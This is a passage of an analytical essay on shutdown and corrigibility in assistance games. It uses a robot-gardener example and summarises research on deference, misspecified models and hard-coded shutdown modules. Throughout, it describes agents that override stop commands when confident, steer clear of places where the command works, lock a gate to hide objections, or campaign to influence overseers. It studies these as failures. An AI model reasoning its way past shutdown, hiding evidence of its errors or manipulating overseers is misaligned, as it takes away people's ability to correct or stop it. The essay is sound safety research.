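- She made a mistake, perhaps by confusing this shelf with another.
- She wants something else. The lift would go as predicted, but she doesn't want the item moved.
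- The prediction is wrong. She wants the item, but she can see that fetching it will bring the stack down.

If she made a mistake, the robot can carry on. If she wants something else, it should stop the task and revise its belief about θ. If its prediction is wrong, it should stop, keep that belief, and look at the shelf again.

A confident agent will usually conclude that the human made a mistake. Suppose a robot believes its plan is good (+10) with probability 0.95 and bad (−20) otherwise, so the plan is worth 8.5. It expects the human to press the shutdown button with probability 0.9 if the plan is bad and 0.2 if it is good. By Bayes' rule, a press lowers the robot's confidence in the plan only to 81%. The plan is still worth about 4.3, so the robot overrides her.

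This robot treats the press as evidence and nearly quadruples its estimate of the chance that the plan is bad. If its original 95% confidence in the plan was accurate, four out of five such objections are mistakes, and the robot is right to override them. But an overconfident world model could assign the same 95% to plans that are good only 60% of the time. In that case, three out of four objections are justified, and carrying on after one has an expected value of −12.5.

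### Blaming the wrong cause

In that example, a plan could be bad for any reason. Now suppose the robot gardener is about to dig a flower bed, and the owner tells it to stop because she knows a water pipe runs under the spot. The table compares a robot that can represent the pipe with one whose model assumes there is nothing under the soil.

| Explanation | Belief before the command | Chance that she gives the command | Belief after, if the robot can represent the pipe | Belief after, if it can't |
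|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the bed and digging is safe | 80% | 20% | 47% | 78% |
| She doesn't want the bed | 5% | 90% | 13% | 22% |
| She wants the bed, but digging will burst a pipe | 15% | 90% | 40% | – |

The robot that can't represent the pipe starts by assigning 94% and 6% to the other two explanations, which keeps them in the same proportion. If a good job is again worth 10 and a bad one −20, digging is now worth −5.9 to the robot that can represent the pipe, so it stops. The other robot values digging at 3.4, so it digs and bursts the pipe.

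If she shouts again in time, and the robot treats the second command as independent evidence, it becomes 56% sure that she doesn't want the bed, and it stops. But it has learned something false about her. It may refuse to dig flower beds anywhere, and if she later asks for a fence post in the same spot, it will dig there. More commands won't correct this, because the robot can only explain each one as a mistake or as a result of her tastes.

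In Thorstad's account, an agent that receives a shutdown request also changes its beliefs about what will happen if it carries on. This requires the agent to allow that its forecast could be wrong. Benavoli and colleagues point out that assistance games often don't allow for this. The AI learns how the world works independently of the human's beliefs, and infers only her tastes from her choices. The two may then make different decisions even if they share tastes, because their beliefs differ.

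### When she and the robot expect different things

A person's choices depend on what she expects as well as on what she wants. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, describe the value she places on action a in situation s as:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

T is the probability she assigns to the action leading to situation s′, R is the reward, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. Standard methods replace T with the real dynamics and look for the R that best explains her choices. If her expectations differ from the real dynamics, these methods learn the wrong R. For example, a driver who brakes too late on an icy road because she expects the car to stop sooner would seem to want to skid.

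Reddy and colleagues instead estimate T from her behaviour on tasks where they already know the goal, then use it to infer her goals on new tasks. They need several such tasks because a single one allows the useless explanation that she thinks every action leads straight to the target. In a simulated grid, the standard method failed to learn the goals of users with false beliefs, and theirs learned them accurately. Estimating goals and beliefs together from the same behaviour worked better than guessing, but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

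They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players often crashed, as if they thought gravity was weaker than it was. The program learned a slower version of the game's physics that explained their choices better than the real physics did. It then worked out where each player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. Players landed successfully more often with this help. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

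The method assumes that the machine knows the real dynamics, so it treats every disagreement as the human's error. This is safe in a game whose physics the programmers wrote. In the garden, a robot using this method could conclude that the owner wants a flower bed and wrongly believes there is a pipe. It would then dig to help her, and if she repeated her command to stop, it would become more confident that she held this false belief.

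Her command alone can't show whether the pipe exists, because she would object just as strongly if she only imagined it. The robot therefore has to consider how reliable she is. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the pipe exists, and she would believe in the pipe 95% of the time if it exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Learning that she believes in it should raise the robot's estimate to 68%. If the robot starts at 0%, its estimate stays at 0% however reliable she is.

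A slightly wrong estimate may be a smaller problem than a model that doesn't include the possibility of a pipe. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives conditions under which a better model of the human always leads to more accurate inferred rewards. In its simulations, small errors in the human model didn't cause large errors in the inferred rewards when those conditions were likely to hold.

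### A mistake that no order can correct

Carey used small games to test whether a shutdown command protects people from an agent with an error in its code. The human's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of agents, a programming error flips a sign, so the agent values the risky path at 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so a faulty agent takes the risky path whatever the human orders and whatever it learns about θ.

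In 5% of games, the agent is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever she does. Carey then added a shutdown command and changed how the agent handled it.

| Version of the game | What a faulty agent does | Can she get a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdown command | Takes the risky path | No |
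| The agent decides whether to obey the command | Ignores it | No |
| The response to the command is hard-coded | Stops | Yes, 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the agent can avoid places where the command works | Avoids them | No |
| As above, with a large reward for stopping | Stops, as a sound agent also does | No, 0 |

In the hard-coded version, the human gets 0.9 by ordering the safe path and then ordering a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. She gets 1 from sound agents and 0 from faulty ones. In the version where the agent can avoid the command, Carey also tried compensating it for the reward it would lose by stopping, as in Armstrong's utility indifference. This worked if the detour slightly reduced the agent's reward, but failed if the detour increased it even slightly.

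The error in Carey's example is in the reward function, but an error in the world model can lead to the same choice. A planner compares the values of the outcomes it predicts. If it wrongly predicts that the risky path ends somewhere worth 54, it will take that path and ignore the human. A hard-coded stop would still work, since it uses neither the prediction nor the reward.

Experience can correct a wrong prediction, but not a wrong reward function. A gardening agent that predicted dry soil can see the water when the pipe bursts and may learn from it, though only after the damage is done. If its reward function has the wrong sign, it will count the flood as a success.

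### Checking how well the robot predicted earlier orders

An agent might discover that its model is wrong before it faces an important command. Milli and colleagues studied robots that describe each action by a list of features, such as its speed or its distance from the flowers, and use θ to give each feature a weight. In simulations, robots missing a feature the human cares about obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient, and still did better than the robot that simply followed orders. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

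In one of their examples, a robot has three possible actions, with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The last action is best if the two weights have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights θ make the middle action the single best choice, so the robot never follows an order to take it. If the middle action is standing still, the robot will never obey an order to stop. A person might give that order because of something the features leave out, but the robot cannot represent that reason.

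Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to choose the same action. A robot that adopts whichever θ makes the orders most likely should nearly always pass this check if its features are complete. If it fails too often, it assumes its model is wrong and obeys all later orders. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when the features were complete.

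Carey objects that the check uses the same model that might be broken. Suppose a robot confuses two actions, "switch off" and "stand by", and stands by whenever it means to do either. It sees the owner's orders for either action as the same, predicts them perfectly and passes the trial. From then on, it can ignore every instruction to switch off without noticing.

The trial may also end before she has ordered a shutdown. If one order in a hundred is a shutdown, there is about a 90% chance that ten orders include none. Designers could add rehearsed shutdowns and have someone confirm that the robot turned off. This would catch the confused labels, but it wouldn't reveal the pipe, because a robot can understand all her orders and still be wrong about what is under the soil.

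### Noticing that no explanation fits

Robotics researchers have also tried to make robots notice when their models can't explain a person's behaviour. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) reinterprets β, the usual measure of a person's reliability, as the robot's confidence in its model of her. If she walks somewhere unexpected, β falls, and the robot considers a wider range of places she might go next.

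*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to learning what people want. Most methods estimate which θ is correct, but the robot in this paper also estimates whether any θ is correct, by keeping a joint belief over θ and β. In one test, a robot arm carrying a cup could represent only three concerns: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It received a simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over every θ and settled on the lowest values of β.

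In another example, a person pushed the arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot could represent only its distance from the table. With β fixed, the robot misread the pushes as instructions about the table, and its path began to oscillate. When it estimated β from each push, it changed much less. The estimate is:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is her push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is how much she dislikes effort. A hard sideways shove that slightly lowers the mug is a wasteful way to move it towards the table, so the robot infers that she was probably trying to do something else.

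A press carries much less information, because it has no direction or strength. Any θ under which stopping is better than finishing explains it well. In the flower bed example, the hypothesis that she doesn't want the bed predicts the command with probability 0.9, so the robot has no sign that its model is incomplete. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a robot can often explain an input reasonably well with the wrong hypothesis, especially if it has many to choose from, and that it may need much more input before it finds that none of them fits.

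Collecting that input takes time. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) examines how long a robot needs to detect that its model can't explain a person's behavior, and how this depends on the robot's initial confidence. Suppose a robot is 95% sure of its model, and each puzzling action is twice as likely if the model is wrong as if it is right. The robot needs to see five such actions before it thinks the model is probably wrong, but an owner trying to save a water pipe may have time for only one command.

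Once its confidence is low, the robot still has to decide what to do. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification. For a robot that occasionally receives corrections during its own task, they suggest it may be appropriate to dismiss the corrections it can't explain and carry on. Dismissing a shutdown command would be dangerous. The robot with the 95% plan values carrying on at 4.3 if it trusts its human model, but at 8.5 if it decides it doesn't understand the human. A designer who wants low confidence to make the robot stop has to add that rule separately.

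### Does deference end once the agent has learned enough?

An agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring as it learns. The entry *updated deference* on the forum LessWrong calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". Designers might hope to persuade an uncertain AI to accept shutdown because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the AI may decide it is better to learn the goal by observing people, after which it has no reason to defer.

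The robot gardener obeyed a stop command when it was 70% sure that the rose bush should be removed. After the owner stayed silent just once, its confidence rose to 95%, and at that level it overrides the next stop command.

Milli and colleagues prove a more general result for a series of independent decisions. If a robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, the probability that it obeys an order converges to the probability that the order is the best one. They present this as a benefit, because the robot then corrects more of the human's mistakes. Some defenders of assistance games likewise reply that an agent that really knows what people want should sometimes refuse to be switched off.

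Critics doubt that the agent will have learned the right thing, because an agent with a misspecified model can finish learning and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games. In its example, people build an AI to pursue their preferences, and it plans to cover the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. Watching people could settle the colour, but the AI would then have no uncertainty left and would still be wrong about the paperclips.

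Defenders of deference could also reply that an agent can be wrong about things other than θ. Even if the gardener knows for certain that the owner wants a flower bed, it can still learn about the pipe from her command. *The Veto Variable* makes a similar point about an agent that is certain of its goal but expects people to catch some of its errors. An agent can still have this reason to defer after it becomes certain of θ, since new places and tasks keep giving it new ways to be wrong. It loses this reason if it also becomes certain of its predictions.

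### How an agent's actions can hide its mistakes

An agent's own behaviour partly determines what evidence it receives. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, adapt a theory from economics about agents that learn with flawed models. The agent acts, observes the consequences, adopts whichever of its hypotheses fits them best, and chooses its next action accordingly. The best-fitting hypothesis m minimises:

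Σ π(a) · D(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_m(·|a))

Here π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, Q gives the true probabilities of the consequences, and Q_m gives the probabilities under m. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so a hypothesis can be completely wrong about it and still fit perfectly. The agent is trapped if its action produces data that support a false belief and that belief makes the action look best.

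A robot gardener could trap itself by locking the gate before it digs. Its cameras can't distinguish digging up a treasured bush from digging up an unwanted one, so the owner's reaction is its only evidence of harm. Suppose the robot believes that 95% of its jobs are good, although only 60% are. The payoffs and the chances of a press are the same as before.

| | By the robot's estimate | In reality |
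|---|---|---|
| Lock the gate and dig | 8.5 | −2 |
| Let her decide | 7.5 | 4 |

The robot keeps the gate locked, so it never sees the objections that would correct its estimate. Designers could make it leave the gate open for some randomly chosen jobs. The robot estimates that doing this loses 1 point each time, so the designers would have to require it.

A robot with a misspecified model may not learn when its owner's commands are justified, even if it always finds out afterwards whether she was right. Suppose the robot overrides every command. Her commands are justified 10% of the time on the lawn and 90% of the time near pipes, and one command in fifty concerns a pipe. If the robot's model has only one number for how often she is right, the best fit is 11.6%. The robot then estimates that overriding her is worth about 6.5 everywhere, although near a pipe it is worth −17. More data from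 the same mix of jobs will only make the robot more confident in 11.6%. To correct the error, it needs a model with separate numbers for lawns and pipes.

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on six families of language models, looking at sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception. They did not test shutdown. They conclude that whether a model behaves safely depends on which beliefs it can hold, and that adjusting rewards and penalties alone may not help. They recommend designing those beliefs directly. For shutdown, this would mean making sure the agent can represent the possibility that its own forecast is wrong.

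### Stopping without an explanation

An agent with a fixed shutdown rule doesn't have to work out why it was given a command, but it also stops for mistaken ones. If the robot with the 95% plan is right about its chances, obeying every command scores 1 point less per job on average than ignoring them all. If the true probability that its plans are good is p, ignoring commands scores an average of 20p − 18 points more per job than obeying them, so obeying is better when p is below 0.9.

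A designer may therefore want the robot to obey even when it calculates that carrying on is better. Suppose the designer knows that the 95% estimate is right for four out of five such robots, but that the fifth robot's plans are good only 60% of the time. Ignoring commands is then worth 0.4 less per job than obeying them, averaged over all five. Each robot has only its own estimate of 95%, so it would conclude that ignoring commands is better.

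Carey argues that a shutdown button is a last resort, so it shouldn't depend on a perfect prior, reward function or list of actions. Carey recommends a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Ideally, engineers would verify its code rigorously. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey considers this feasible within assistance games, but the game in which agents avoid the command shows why the module alone isn't enough.

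*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds these incentives into the agent's score. The score has terms for deference, access to the switch, honesty, limited side effects and the task, in descending order of weight. An agent earns +1 on the deference term if it waits for the human, and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. The robot with the 95% plan would gain 1 point on the task by bypassing the owner, but with a deference weight of 1,000 it would lose 2,000 points on deference.

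The paper also covers agents that learn these terms imperfectly. For a single decision, the probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or causes avoidable side effects is at most:

C · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

ε_model is the largest error in the learned score, ε_ctrl is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and C is smaller when the weights are further apart. Suppose task values run from −20 to 20 and the weights are 1,000, 300, 200, 100 and 1. In the most favourable case, C is about 0.021, so if both errors are 0.2, the probability of failure is at most about 2%. But ε_model is the largest error in any situation, including ones unlike the training data. If the agent has learned to wait only for familiar kinds of jobs, its error elsewhere may be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

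An agent that obeys every command could still try to make commands less frequent. *The Veto Variable* analyses this incentive for an agent that is certain of its goal and sees no value in correction. If people override the agent with probability v and each override loses it L, their power to intervene reduces its expected result by d = vL. A campaign to influence the overseers then brings a net gain of:

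qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

The campaign succeeds with probability q, in which case it recovers Δ of the loss. Carrying it out reduces the agent's payoff by c, and with probability p it provokes an override worth −d′. The paper deliberately gives no estimates, but suppose v is 5% and L is 60, so d is 3. If the campaign has a 50% chance of recovering 2, reduces the payoff by 0.2 and has a 1% chance of provoking an override that loses 60, the net gain is 0.23. The agent would go ahead, even though it would stop if anyone told it to.

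The result changes if the agent expects its overseers to catch some of its errors. If the campaign would deprive the agent of corrections worth 0.5, the agent would end up 0.27 worse off overall, so it would do better to leave its overseers alone. An agent that rules out errors in its predictions gives those corrections no value. The paper also warns that the expected value of corrections falls as the agent becomes more competent, so they protect people only while the agent expects to need them.
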